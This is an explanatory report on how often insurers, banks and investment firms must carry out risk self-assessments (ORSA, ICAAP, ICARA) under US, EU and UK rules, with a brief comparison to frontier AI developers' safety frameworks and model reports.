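# Annual and event-triggered risk self-assessment in insurance, banking and frontier AI

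## What is a risk self-assessment, and what decides when it is done?

A risk self-assessment is a firm's own documented judgement of its risks and of whether its resources and controls are adequate. A firm makes one because a supervisor requires it or because the firm has committed to it in a published policy. Insurers carry out an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA), and banks an Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP). Both do so on a regular cycle, usually yearly, and again when their risks change significantly. Companies that build the most capable AI models now write similar assessments, but their products can change several times in a year. It is therefore harder for them than for insurers to decide how long an assessment stays valid and what, besides the date, should trigger a new one.

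### Why supervisors ask firms to assess themselves

A supervisor examines a firm periodically and from outside, while the firm holds the data and knows its own plans. In the 2008 financial crisis, American International Group, a large US insurer, was nearly ruined by a London affiliate that sold no insurance and had lost heavily on high-risk investments. State regulators had rules for the licensed insurance companies but could not see enough of the group around them. *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment* (2026), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), describes the ORSA as part of their response. State regulators set common standards through the NAIC, whose model law on the ORSA took effect in 2015. The requirement applies to insurers with more than $500 million in annual premium and groups with more than $1 billion, and it produces about 300 reports a year.

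Bank supervisors drew a related lesson. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, recalls in its guide to the ICAAP (ECB, 2026) that the crisis forced banks to rebuild their capital when this was most difficult. Banks had held too little capital against many risks because they had identified and assessed those risks badly. A required self-assessment is meant to make banks identify and assess their risks earlier, while they can still act on the result.

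The weakness of self-assessment is that a firm judging its own risks may prefer a comfortable answer. Supervisors respond partly by requiring formal statements from the firm's leaders. A euro-area bank's management body signs a yearly statement that its capital is adequate, and a US insurer's chief risk officer, or another executive responsible for risk management, attests that the company applies the process it describes. Supervisors also expect people within the firm who are independent of the business lines to review the assessment. These measures don't remove the conflict of interest, but they make it possible to trace a careless or flattering assessment to someone.

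### What an ORSA and an ICAAP contain

The NAIC's guidance manual for insurers (2025) divides the ORSA report into three parts. The first describes the risk framework: who is responsible for each risk, how much risk the insurer is willing to bear, and how it notices changes. The second estimates the size of each material risk under normal and stressed conditions. The third compares the capital the whole group needs with the capital it has, now and over the business plan. If the plan would leave a gap, the insurer must explain how it will change the plan or find more capital to close it. US regulators set no standard list of stresses, so each insurer chooses those that suit its own risks, although the regulator may comment on the choice.

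An ICAAP covers similar ground from two perspectives. Under what the ECB calls the normative perspective, the bank projects whether it will keep meeting its capital requirements for at least the next three years, in both expected and adverse conditions. Under the economic perspective, it assesses whether its capital would cover its risks at their economic value, regardless of the accounting rules. If a bond has lost market value but is still recorded at its old price, the bank counts the loss immediately under the economic perspective, while under the normative perspective the loss may appear only later, for instance when the bank has to sell.

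Both kinds of assessment supplement a capital formula rather than replace it. A formula applies set rules to a firm's accounts to produce a minimum, and a firm that falls below it can expect the supervisor to intervene. The result is comparable across firms and hard to dispute, but the formula is blunt. Suppose an invented insurer, Northgate Mutual, sells storm cover along one stretch of coast and plans to double that business. A formula based on last year's accounts would not reflect the plan, which an ORSA should take into account. The NAIC warns insurers not to read the capital figure in an ORSA as the level at which regulators intervene, because it represents the capital the group needs to achieve its business objectives.

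*ICPs and ComFrame* (2024), the global standard set by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), also calls for an analysis that looks further ahead than capital rules typically do, for example three to five years. The analysis includes reverse stress testing, in which the insurer starts from its own failure and works back to the events that could cause it. In EU law, the article *Own-risk and solvency assessment supervisory report*, published by the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), requires the insurer's report to include a comparison of its own view of its needs, the regulatory requirement and the funds it actually holds.

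### Four moments that are easy to confuse

An assessment describes the facts as they stood on its as-of date, which European rules call the reference date. It is complete when the board or management has approved it. Filing means sending the assessment or a summary of it to the supervisor, which is a separate duty from doing the assessment. In the United States the regulator receives a summary, which the NAIC's model law (2012) defines as confidential and high-level. In response, a US commissioner may use the report to decide how soon and how deeply to examine an insurer, and the ECB uses a bank's ICAAP when it sets the capital the bank must hold above the common minimum.

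People who work with the rules also confuse these dates. In 2018 someone asked EIOPA whether an insurer could deliver its ORSA report for 2016 in July 2017. EIOPA replied that it normally expects an insurer to finish a given year's assessment by the end of December, so that the supervisor has the report by mid-January. It treated the date the figures describe as a separate matter, and had left that choice to the insurer in an earlier answer.

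A single submission can have two as-of dates. Euro-area banks send their main ICAAP documents by 15 March each year. In a clarification on these submissions, the ECB (2026) asks for figures as at the preceding year-end and a statement of management's view of capital at the time of submission, which can be about ten weeks later.

The gaps can add up to about eleven months. Northgate Mutual, for example, takes its figures from the end of 2024, models its scenarios in the spring and summer of 2025, presents the results to its board in November and files on 1 December.

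| Date | What happens | Time since the as-of date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | As-of date | none |
| 18 November 2025 | The board approves the assessment | 10½ months |
| 1 December 2025 | Northgate files its report | 11 months |
| 31 March 2026 | The supervisor responds | 15 months |
| 30 November 2026 | Last day before the next report arrives | 23 months |

Northgate files its report every twelve months and has missed no deadline, yet for most of 2026 the newest report its supervisor has describes the company as it was more than a year earlier. These dates are invented but plausible. In an example in the NAIC's manual, a report for one year-end may arrive as late as the next year-end. Some US regulators would like all reports earlier in the year, in time for their own annual analysis of insurance groups. The meeting papers in the NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Implementation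 (E) Subgroup* (2026) include an objection to a possible deadline of 1 July. The respondent preferred 1 December because modelling, controls and board review take that long. With a 1 July deadline, the information in Northgate's latest report would never be more than 18 months old, but its board would have five months less to challenge the contents than with a 1 December deadline.

The table somewhat overstates the problem, because an ORSA looks ahead and a report with old figures may still contain the scenario that is now coming true. Northgate's stress tests may already cover worse storms than usual, for example. But if Northgate has since bought a rival, its projections start from a balance sheet and a business plan that no longer exist. People inside the firm also know things that the filed report doesn't contain. The ECB treats the ICAAP as a continuous process and expects a bank's management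 to receive its results at least every quarter, and a US commissioner can ask for newer information during the year.

### The calendar and the trigger

A calendar cycle requires a firm to repeat its assessment after a fixed time, whatever has happened. A significant-change trigger requires an assessment when the firm's risk profile changes materially, whatever the date. An assessment made for this reason outside the cycle is called an ad hoc assessment. The IAIS standard has both rules, requiring insurers to perform the ORSA regularly and to undertake a new one after significant changes in their risk profile. The ECB expects banks to have a defined process for adjusting the ICAAP to material changes, such as new markets, services or products, or changes in the structure of the group.

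A fixed date is easy for anybody to check. If Northgate's report is due on 1 December and has not arrived by the 2nd, the supervisor can tell it is late without knowing anything about storms. A fixed date also makes the firm look at everything at once, including changes too gradual to count as events. If Northgate's coastal business grew by 3 per cent a quarter, no single quarter would look like a significant change, but after two years the exposure would be more than 25 per cent larger. A yearly assessment should catch that, especially as US insurers must summarise material changes in the ORSA since the year before.

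However, a yearly schedule stays the same in a quiet year and in a crisis, and repetition can make the assessment routine. One respondent in the NAIC's papers described health insurers' reports that range from a handful of pages to over five hundred. The respondent said that length often reflects what a company once submitted, because regulators seldom let it remove anything. The complaint comes from an industry with an interest in shorter reports, but it plausibly explains how a yearly document can grow without anyone thinking harder about the risks.

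A trigger rule requires a new assessment when the firm's risks change significantly. If Northgate buys its rival in February, a new assessment should begin in February, while the decisions that depend on it are still open. But somebody has to notice the change, judge it significant and admit it to people who may then ask for more capital. The firm usually makes that judgement, and a firm that has misread its risks is less likely to notice that they have changed. Compliance is also harder to check than under an annual rule, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether nothing significant happened in a year or the firm failed to act on something that did. This is a good reason to have both rules. The annual assessment limits how long a missed trigger can go uncorrected, and the trigger covers changes that occur between annual assessments.

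### The same idea in AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest general capability of the day. It releases a model by making it available to customers or the public. The company may also use the model in its own work, either before releasing it or without ever doing so, which is called internal deployment. Some risks begin with internal deployment, such as theft of the model or harmful actions by the model on the company's own systems, so an assessment tied to the release date can come too late for them.

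For frontier AI developers, two kinds of document serve the purpose that an ORSA or ICAAP serves in finance. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It typically sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards, such as the ability to give substantial help to somebody building a biological weapon. A model report describes one model's capabilities, risks and safeguards, and is often called a system card when the developer publishes it at release. The framework resembles the opening part of an ORSA, and the model report resembles the part on exposures. But an ORSA covers a whole firm or group, while a model report covers one product, so a developer can have a recent report on every model and still have no recent assessment of the company as a whole.

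The larger difference is that financial firms mainly assess whether their capital is adequate, while AI developers assess their safeguards against misuse or misbehaviour, their security against theft of the model, and their evidence that the model is safe enough to use or release. Capital comes in a single unit, so a firm can add up its needs and compare the total with what it holds, whereas an AI developer cannot combine its safeguards into a ratio to compare with a minimum. Capital also absorbs losses from any source, including causes that nobody foresaw, but a filter that blocks questions about pathogens does nothing against a stolen model. And capital pays for losses after they have happened, while a safeguard has to prevent or contain the harm.

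The comparison with finance is therefore weakest on the question of how much is enough, and stronger on governance, controls and timing. Finance also has risks that are hard to measure. The NAIC accepts a qualitative assessment of certain operational and reputational risks, and the IAIS wants insurers to state which of their risks they cannot quantify. Even on timing, the comparison is imperfect. If Northgate's assessment is out of date, the company still has capital to meet a loss that the assessment missed, whereas a developer in the same position may have only safeguards that it tested against an earlier model.

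## When must insurers assess themselves, and when must they report?

In both the United States and the European Union, an insurer must assess itself regularly and again after a significant change in its risks. An EU insurer must send its supervisor the results of every assessment, including those prompted by such a change, but a US insurer can complete one in May and not report on it until December, unless a regulator asks sooner.

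### The US duty to assess

State legislatures write most US insurance law. The NAIC drafts model acts, and each legislature decides whether to enact them and in what words. The states had a strong reason to enact the ORSA model act. *Own Risk Solvency Assessment (ORSA)*, a position page from the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, describes the act as an accreditation standard that every state had to enact by the start of 2018. Accreditation is the NAIC's certification that a state supervises its insurers to a common standard.

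Under section 4 of the NAIC's *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012), an insurer or its group must conduct an ORSA at least once a year, and again whenever the risks of either change significantly. The New Hampshire General Court's *ORSA Requirement* (2013) and the Iowa Legislature's *Own risk and solvency assessment requirement* (2013) follow the model closely. Wisconsin's version, in FindLaw's *Own risk and solvency assessment requirement*, states the same duty in reverse order, requiring an assessment whenever an insurer's risk profile changes significantly, and at least annually. This order makes it easier to see that significant changes determine when an insurer needs a new assessment, and that a year is the longest it may go without one.

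Because the requirement also mentions the group, a change at a parent or sister company can require a new ORSA even if the insurer's own business has not changed. Regulators were concerned about such cases after American International Group nearly collapsed in 2008.

The act does not define a significant change or set a deadline for an ad hoc assessment after one. The closest guidance is in the NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Guidance Manual* (2025), which asks each insurer to describe the tools it uses to monitor and respond to changes in its risk profile. The manual names economic changes, operational changes and changes in business strategy as causes. An insurer might set its own thresholds, such as a given fall in its capital or an acquisition above a given size, but the NAIC doesn't prescribe any.

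### The US duty to file

Under the filing rules in Section 5 of the act, an insurer submits its ORSA summary report when the commissioner requests it, and no more than once each year. If the insurer belongs to a group, it must also send the report, without waiting for a request, to the commissioner of the group's lead state, which coordinates supervision of the group. The NAIC adds in a drafting note that the report should in any event arrive once a year, at a time that may vary with the insurer's planning cycle. The act therefore requires exactly one report a year from a group.

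Section 4 requires a new assessment after a significant change, but section 5 does not require a new report. Suppose that Northgate Mutual, the invented insurer that filed its last report on 1 December 2025, buys its rival in February 2026. It must conduct a new ORSA, but the act does not require it to file again before December 2026. If Northgate keeps to its usual dates, that report will use figures from the end of 2025, before the purchase. Northgate should discuss the purchase in the report's summary of changes and projections, but the first report with year-end figures that include the rival will arrive in December 2027, about 21 months after the deal.

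Early press accounts did not clearly distinguish assessing from filing. PropertyCasualty360 (2012) reported that insurers would generally provide reports to regulators at least annually, and that the frequency might depend on the company's risks and finances and on the economic environment. By that description, a regulator could expect extra reports in a bad year. Whittaker, writing in Risk.net after the NAIC had approved the act, expected all US insurers to file every year.

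The text of the act supports neither account. It sets one report a year as the maximum, whereas PropertyCasualty360 described that as the minimum, and it exempts the smaller insurers that Whittaker included. In its overview of the act, the NAIC likewise says that insurers file with their own regulators on request, and with the lead state whether or not anyone asks. PropertyCasualty360's list of factors closely resembles a list in the NAIC's manual about how deeply a commissioner reviews an insurer, so the article may have mistaken closer review for more frequent reporting. However, a state can change the model act when enacting it, and the NAIC advises insurers to check the law of their home state.

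The act's penalty also applies to filing. An insurer that files late without just cause must pay a set amount for each day of delay, up to a maximum that the state chooses. The act sets no specific penalty for failing to reassess after a significant change. The risk officer's attestation only partly fills this gap, because it covers this requirement only if the insurer has described how its process responds to significant changes.

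There is a reasonable case for keeping ad hoc assessments inside the firm, since an insurer that had to send every one to its regulator might hesitate to start one, or might write it for the regulator instead of its own board. In a comment letter included in the NAIC's *Joint Meeting of the Group Solvency Issues (E) Working Group* (2026), the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, objected that proposed changes to the manual conflated the ORSA, an internal assessment, with the summary report, a regulatory filing. Regulators accepted the point and changed the wording. But if ad hoc assessments stay private, a commissioner who receives only the annual report depends on the insurer's own account of how it responded to changes during the year.

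### How a filing date affects the assessment

The duties to assess and to report are separate in law, but setting a date for one can change the timing of the other. The manual had let the filing date vary with each insurer's planning. In 2026 regulators revised it to add an exception for states that have adopted a specific date and to encourage earlier filing, which some regulators wanted.

The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies asked the regulators to drop the exception. It argued in a letter, also among the NAIC's meeting papers, that the wording might encourage states to set dates that didn't match insurers' planning, forcing insurers to change when they assess their risks. UnitedHealth Group, a large health insurer, defended the existing timing because it follows the yearly cycle of risk assessment and business planning. Both have an interest in keeping their present schedules,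 but their concern is real. If an insurer completes its business plan in October and must file in July, it has to assess either last year's plan or a new one that the board hasn't settled.

The regulators kept the exception. They were still finding out how many states it concerned, and had sent out a survey in May 2026 to learn which ones had their own filing dates. The adopted text appears in the NAIC's *Financial Condition (E) Committee August 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026), which record that the subgroup responsible for the ORSA and its parent working group both approved it on 23 July. Under the manual's procedure, the NAIC must also adopt the changes at its autumn meeting before they take effect on 1 January 2027.

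### The first report

The act gives an insurer one year following the year in which it exceeds the premium threshold before the act applies to it. This wording left some doubt about when the first report was due, so the NAIC added an example to the 2025 edition of its manual. The 2026 revision leaves the example unchanged.

Suppose an insurer outside any group first exceeds $500 million in annual premium in 2026, as shown in its financial statement at 31 December. Under the NAIC's example, it prepares an ORSA report for the year ended 31 December 2027 and files it by 31 December 2028, or by an earlier date in 2028 if its state has set one. The regulator may therefore receive the report two years after the insurer passed the threshold, and the figures in it may be a year old by then.

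The delay gives a new filer time to build a risk function, collect data and involve its board. However, insurers usually pass the threshold by growing, and rapid growth is one of the changes an ORSA should examine. The significant-change trigger does not apply during 2027, because the insurer does not yet have to comply with any part of the act.

During this period, a commissioner may still require an exempt insurer to conduct an ORSA and file a report under the NAIC's model act because of unique circumstances, such as the type and volume of its business or its ownership. The commissioner may also do so if the insurer's capital has fallen to a level at which regulators intervene, or if the insurer shows other signs of trouble. The manual also lists concern about a rapidly growing concentration of risk. Utah's version of the act, in Utah LexGraph's *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency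 Assessment Act*, contains a similar power. The regulator therefore decides whether circumstances call for an assessment by an exempt insurer, while insurers already within the act decide this themselves.

### What a commissioner can ask for between reports

Despite the limit of one report a year, a commissioner can ask for other information. Under section 7 of the model act, insurers must keep documentation and supporting information and produce them during an examination or on request. These records seem to include the papers from an ad hoc assessment. The manual also mentions policies on underwriting, investment, claims and reinsurance, which show how the insurer manages its risks in practice.

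The NAIC's manual is most specific about capital. Each report should compare the group's capital needs with the previous year's and explain any changes. A commissioner may also ask for this information during the year if material changes in the economy or the insurer's circumstances make it necessary for supervision. If Northgate's regulator learns of the February purchase from a newspaper, it can ask in March how the deal affects the group's capital.

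This power is useful, but the regulator has to know when to use it. Acquisitions, hurricanes and stock market falls are public, but a regulator is less likely to hear that an insurer has loosened its underwriting standards or that one of its models is wrong. In such cases the insurer may conduct an ad hoc assessment, and the commissioner may never know to ask for the papers, even if entitled to see them.

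The model act also lets a commissioner exchange ORSA documents with foreign supervisors, provided that the recipient agrees to keep them confidential. If a European parent sends its own supervisor an ad hoc assessment, a US commissioner who oversees one of the parent's subsidiaries could therefore obtain a copy. An insurer may meet its annual US filing duty with the most recent comparable report that its group has given to another supervisor, in the US or abroad.

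### The EU rule

Article 45 of Solvency II, the EU's insurance directive, requires insurers to perform the ORSA "regularly and without any delay following any significant change in their risk profile". The directive does not currently specify how often "regularly" is, but supervisors treat the assessment as yearly. In a 2018 answer, for example, EIOPA assumed that an insurer would complete one assessment for each year.

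The main difference from the US rule is in the next paragraph of the article, which requires insurers to inform their supervisor of the results of *each* assessment, including ad hoc ones, without waiting for a request. The EU's detailed rules, in Delegated Regulation 2015/35, give the insurer two weeks after concluding an assessment to send the report. This fits EIOPA's timetable for the yearly assessment, but because the two weeks run from the end of the work, the same deadline applies to an assessment that ends at another time of year, such as May.

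Suppose a European insurer also buys a rival in February 2026, and its board approves a new assessment on 15 May. The supervisor should have the report by 29 May. If Northgate's board also approves its own ad hoc assessment on 15 May, Northgate need not report before 1 December. By then the merger may be complete, and a supervisor with doubts about it would have fewer options.

Under the European rule, supervisors still receive an ad hoc assessment only if the insurer has recognised a significant change and acted on it. Neither Article 45 nor the US act defines a significant change. The phrase "without any delay" does not limit how long the assessment may take, so an insurer that started in February and was still modelling in September would not yet owe its supervisor a report, although the supervisor could reasonably ask why the work had taken so long. The duty to report may also give European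 insurers a reason to set a high bar for significance. The wording of the rules does not show how strong that effect is, but the pandemic offered a better test.

### Recalculating the capital requirement

Under Article 45 of Solvency II, the ORSA may not be used to calculate a capital requirement. Insurers calculate the Solvency Capital Requirement, the capital they must hold by law, with a standard formula or their own approved model, and it has separate rules on timing.

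Article 102 of *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), known as Solvency II, requires insurers to calculate their capital requirement at least once a year and report the result. Between calculations, they must monitor both the requirement and the funds available to meet it. If an insurer's risk profile deviates significantly from the assumptions behind the last reported figure, it must recalculate without delay and report again. The supervisor may also require a recalculation if there is evidence that the risk profile has changed significantly since the last report.

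This trigger is more precise than the one for the ORSA. Article 45 refers to a significant change in the risk profile without naming a starting point, while Article 102 compares the current profile with the assumptions behind a figure the insurer reported on a known date. If the insurer assumed that no single storm would cost it more than €200 million, and its exposure has since grown so that one could cost €300 million, there is little room to dispute that the two differ, though the insurer and the supervisor may still disagree about whether the difference is significant. Article 102 also expressly allows the supervisor to start the process on its own evidence.

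An event may require an insurer to recalculate its capital requirement, carry out a new ORSA, or both. The capital requirement covers a one-year horizon, so a decision to enter a risky new market in three years may change the projections in the ORSA without changing the capital requirement. A sudden change in the insurer's present exposures is more likely to affect both. In its ORSA, the insurer must also consider how far its risk profile deviates from the assumptions behind its capital requirement, so an ad hoc ORSA can reveal a deviation that obliges it to recalculate.

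### Relaxing the calendar but keeping the trigger

Directive (EU) 2025/2, which applies from 30 January 2027, makes explicit the duty of insurers to assess themselves every year. Insurers that the directive classes as small and non-complex may do so every two years instead, as may certain captives (insurers that a company owns to insure its own risks). All of them must still conduct a new assessment without delay after a significant change.

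It makes sense to let low-risk insurers do regular assessments less often but still require a new one when their business changes. The interval between regular assessments is an advance estimate of how long an assessment stays useful at a given kind of firm. If a captive insures the same factories against the same hazards every year, a second assessment after twelve months will probably repeat the first, at additional cost. But if the parent company builds a chemical plant and insures it through the captive, the captive's low risk in the past no longer justifies the longer interval.

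The longer interval makes the trigger more important. If nobody at an insurer on a two-year cycle recognises a significant change, the oversight may go uncorrected for up to two years instead of one. Small insurers are also likely to have fewer people whose job is to notice such changes. The European approach therefore relies on low-risk firms to change slowly, or to notice when they change quickly.

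US law eases the burden on small insurers differently, by exempting them from the ORSA. Under the model act, an exempt insurer need not conduct one, either every year or after a significant change, unless its commissioner requires it. The smallest European insurers are also outside the scope of Solvency II. But a small European insurer within the directive must still reassess itself after a significant change, while a US insurer with $400 million in premium that is not part of a larger group can double its exposure to hurricanes without having to conduct an ORSA. The exemption threshold depends on premium, which measures the size of an insurer's business but not how quickly its risks are changing.

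The table lists the rules for each type of insurer. Its last row covers the European capital requirement, which is a calculation rather than a self-assessment.

| Rule | Duty to assess | Duty to file | After a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model act, insurers above the threshold | At least yearly | On request, at most once a year; yearly to the lead state of a group without a request | New assessment, but no extra report |
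| US model act, exempt insurers | None, unless the commissioner requires it | None, unless the commissioner requires it | No automatic duty |
| Solvency II, Article 45, until 29 January 2027 | Regularly, in practice yearly | Results of each assessment, within two weeks | New assessment without delay, with its own report |
| Solvency II from 30 January 2027, most insurers | Yearly | Results of each assessment | New assessment without delay, with its own report |
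| Solvency II from 30 January 2027, small and non-complex insurers and certain captives | At least every two years | Results of each assessment | New assessment without delay, with its own report |
| Solvency II, Article 102, capital requirement | Calculation at least yearly | Result of each calculation | Recalculation and new report without delay; the supervisor may also require a recalculation |

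## When must banks reassess their capital?

Supervisors in the euro area, the United Kingdom and the United States expect a bank to have enough capital every day but differ in how quickly it must reassess that capital after a material change in its business. A large US bank has 30 days to send its supervisor a new plan after such a change. Euro-area and British supervisors set no comparable deadline for banks and rely more on figures that banks produce every quarter, month or day.

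### The euro area

Article 73 of the Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to assess and maintain adequate capital "on an ongoing basis" and to review their internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP) regularly, but EU banking law sets no date for the ICAAP. The ECB provides a schedule in its guide, which explains how it interprets the article. The guide isn't law, but a bank has good reason to follow it, because the quality of its ICAAP affects how much capital the ECB requires it to hold.

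Besides signing the yearly statement on capital, a bank reviews its vulnerabilities, updates its inventory of material risks and runs a reverse stress test at least once a year. Every quarter, it checks whether its stress scenarios are still appropriate. For example, an adverse scenario that assumed interest rates would rise by two percentage points is no longer very adverse if they have already risen by one and a half.

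Other work depends on events. A bank corrects its risk inventory whenever it no longer matches the bank's material risks, for example after the bank introduces a new product. It assesses how material changes could affect its capital during the year. The ECB wants it to assess the risks of outsourcing an activity before the arrangement begins. In its clarification on ICAAP submissions, the ECB also says that banks should update their capital plans "swiftly" after material unforeseen developments, such as a geopolitical shock or a change in interest rates, but it does not specify a number of days.

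Banks still file their main documents by 15 March, but since the 2025 review cycle they have also sent new or significantly revised documents throughout the year, either as soon as the documents take effect internally or in batches agreed with the supervisor. For example, a bank that rewrites its method for measuring credit risk in September does not wait until March to send it. Changes to wording or to a department's name don't count as significant revisions.

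Under this arrangement, a bank reports between yearly assessments when it has rewritten a document, which is easier to notice than the significant change in risk that a European insurer must recognise before it reports. The disadvantage is that the supervisor receives only parts of an assessment and may have to work out how a new policy on property lending, for example, affects the whole. Banks must describe how each revised document differs from the previous version, which helps, but the ECB receives the full set of projections only once a year.

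The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes guidelines for bank supervisors across the EU, adds a numerical trigger. Supervisors tell each bank how much capital they consider appropriate above its legal requirements, an amount known as Pillar 2 guidance. As the ECB explains, under the EBA's guidelines on supervisory review, supervisors should expect a bank whose capital falls below this level to notify them and prepare a revised capital plan. Under the same guidelines, supervisors monitor key indicators quarterly and reassess the largest banks in full every year, and smaller ones less often.

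### The United Kingdom

From 1 January 2027, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, will apply separate timetables to small domestic banks and to the rest. In *The Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP)* (2015, last updated July 2026), the PRA asks most banks to update their ICAAP every year, or sooner if changes in their business or environment suggest that their financial resources are no longer adequate.

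The condition is narrower than the ECB's and slightly circular. A bank has to do a new assessment only if it suspects that it is short of capital, but the assessment is how it would normally find out. A bank with a comfortable surplus could enter a new market, decide informally that the surplus was large enough, and wait for the next yearly update. The PRA's guidance on stress testing partly covers this case, because it can apply even when a bank has no doubts about its capital. Banks run stress tests at least annually, but should consider running them more often when their risks call for it, for instance after becoming exposed to a concentration in one sector.

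Small domestic banks will have to update their ICAAP in full only every two years. The PRA's separate statement for them, also called *The Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP)* (2026), combines this longer interval with a broader trigger, which calls for an earlier update after any material change in circumstances. The PRA's examples include balance sheet growth, a move into mortgages with smaller deposits, and changes in market conditions or interest rates. New and growing banks must still update their ICAAP every year, even if they are small. The PRA can also ask a particular bank for a yearly update, for example because its last ICAAP was poor.

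The PRA also has triggers that need little judgement. At least once a quarter, a bank outside the small-bank regime calculates how much set changes in interest rates would reduce the economic value of its equity. This is roughly the present value of its assets minus that of its liabilities, excluding its trading positions. If the fall would exceed 15 per cent of its Tier 1 capital, the capital best able to absorb losses, the bank must notify the PRA immediately. The PRA then reviews whether the risk is excessive or badly managed. For a bank with £2 billion of Tier 1 capital, the threshold is a fall of £300 million.

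A bank must also tell the PRA as soon as practicable if its capital has fallen below its requirement or it expects this to happen. The PRA may then ask for a further assessment of the bank's risks. If the bank expects only to draw on the buffer above the requirement, it should still give notice as early as possible, explaining the cause and how long it will take to rebuild the buffer. Early notice is easier to give because drawing on the buffer isn't a breach, since the buffer exists for bad times.

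### The 30-day rule in the United States

US law contains the most exact trigger of the three. The capital plan rule, in section 225.8 of Title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to bank holding companies (the parents of banks) with at least $100 billion in assets. Each company writes a capital plan. The Federal Reserve's *Application of the Revised Capital Framework to the Capital Plan* describes the plan as covering expected and stressed conditions over nine quarters. The company has to show that it could make its planned dividend payments and share buybacks without running short of capital under stress.

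The rule combines assessment and filing, which the US insurance rules keep separate. The Federal Reserve introduced it in 2011 partly to set out how boards should communicate their capital planning, including material changes to it, and partly to review planned payments to shareholders.

Under the Federal Reserve's rule, as amended in 2021, the company's board must approve the capital plan at least once a year, and the company must submit it by 5 April. Plans were due in early January until the Federal Reserve moved the start of the yearly cycle from 1 October to 1 January in *Capital Plan and Stress Test Rules* (2014).

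The company must update and resubmit its plan within 30 calendar days of determining that there has been, or will be, a material change in its risk profile, financial condition or corporate structure since the last submission. The Federal Reserve may extend the deadline by 60 days, or longer if it sees fit. It may also order a new plan if the old one is incomplete or weak, if a material change has happened or is likely, if markets or the economic outlook have made the scenarios unsuitable, or if the plan or the company's condition raises other supervisory concerns. It used this power on all the large banks in 2020, when the pandemic made their scenarios outdated.

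The 30-day period starts when the company itself determines that a material change has occurred, so a company that is slow to recognise a change also postpones its deadline. It has a motive to delay, because after an event that requires a new plan it needs the Federal Reserve's approval before paying dividends or buying back shares. This restriction sensibly stops a weakened bank from paying out capital while its plan is out of date, but it also discourages companies from admitting a material change. The main protection against such delay is the Federal Reserve's own power to order a new plan.

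Smaller companies under the rule, those in the Federal Reserve's Category IV, face its stress test every two years instead of every year, but they still submit a capital plan annually. Most have between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve aligned its capital planning requirements with this lighter regime in *Capital Planning and Stress Testing Requirements for Large Bank Holding Companies* (2021).

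The stress test determines the stress capital buffer, which is part of the capital a company must hold. Under the 2021 calendar, the test uses figures from the end of December, and the resulting buffer applies for a year from the following 1 October. By the buffer's last day, those figures are 21 months old. If a Category IV company skips a test, the stressed part of its buffer can be based on figures that are 33 months old.

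In April, the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed averaging the results of two consecutive yearly stress tests and starting each new capital buffer on 1 January instead of 1 October. Averaging would reduce the sudden jumps in requirements that make it hard for banks to plan, but the buffer would rest on older data. On the buffer's last day, half of the average would be based on figures 24 months old and half on figures 36 months old. Whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly something else would reveal that a bank's condition had worsened.

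### Investment firms in the UK

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK financial markets, requires investment firms such as brokers and asset managers to carry out a self-assessment called the Internal Capital Adequacy and Risk Assessment (ICARA). According to the FCA's *Reviewing and documenting the ICARA process* (2021), a firm must review it at least once every 12 months and after any material change in its business or operating model, even if it has just finished a scheduled review.

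The FCA says a firm should carry out the extra review before it launches a material new product or merges with another business, as part of its preparation. After an external change, such as an upheaval in its market, the firm should carry out the review "in a timely manner". Once the board has approved the resulting document, the firm has 20 business days to file a questionnaire about it.

The FCA also distinguishes between the dates of the underlying data, the review and the submission, and asks for reasonable intervals between them. It does not specify how long a reasonable interval is, but it can order a firm to report on another date if the information would otherwise arrive too late. Firms may choose their own yearly submission date and change it later, as long as no more than 12 months pass between submissions. For example, a firm that reported on 1 April 2023 could not decide in March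 2024 to delay its next report until December.

### A loan book in month five

Calder, an invented bank, has total assets of 100 billion in the local currency. It has 5.6 billion of best-quality capital and 40 billion of risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky the rules consider them), so its capital ratio is 14 per cent. On 14 May 2027 it pays cash for 5 billion of commercial property loans that were not in its latest assessment. If the loans carry a risk weight of 100 per cent, its risk-weighted assets rise to 45 billion and the ratio falls to 12.4 per cent that day.

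In the United States, if Calder determines on the day of the purchase that the change is material, it has 30 days, until 13 June, to resubmit its capital plan. If it determined this in March, when the deal was only likely, the 30 days would start then, because the rule also covers changes that will happen. If the plan filed by 5 April already described the purchase, Calder would probably not need to submit a second one.

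In the euro area, Calder should adjust its ICAAP as it prepares the deal. Its next quarterly report to management should show the new concentration in property, and it sends the revised documents to the ECB as they take effect. In the UK, Calder can leave the full ICAAP until the next yearly update as long as it believes that capital of 12.4 per cent is still adequate, although it should consider new stress tests for commercial property.

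| Regime | What the purchase sets off | Deadline | Next scheduled submission or update |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | Adjusted ICAAP and risk inventory; revised documents sent to the supervisor | No fixed number of days; documents go when they apply internally or in agreed batches | 15 March 2028, with figures for 31 December 2027 |
| PRA, most banks | Earlier ICAAP update if resources may no longer be adequate; possibly new stress tests | None for the update; immediate notice if the interest-rate limit is exceeded | Yearly update |
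| PRA, a small bank making a proportionate purchase | Earlier ICAAP update, because the balance sheet has changed materially | None | Full update within two years |
| US capital plan rule | New capital plan, and approval needed for payments to shareholders | 30 calendar days from the determination | 5 April 2028 |
| FCA, an investment firm making a comparable acquisition | ICARA review, with analysis before the deal | Questionnaire within 20 business days of board approval | Within 12 months of the last yearly submission |

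The US deadline is easy to enforce once Calder has called the change material. The FCA sets a deadline only for the last step, filing the review after the board approves it. A firm whose board approves the review on 18 June must file by 16 July, but if the board waits until September, the firm has until October. The ECB's approach doesn't depend on a formal finding, so the supervisor may learn of the purchase earliest, but it would find it harder to prove that the bank was late.

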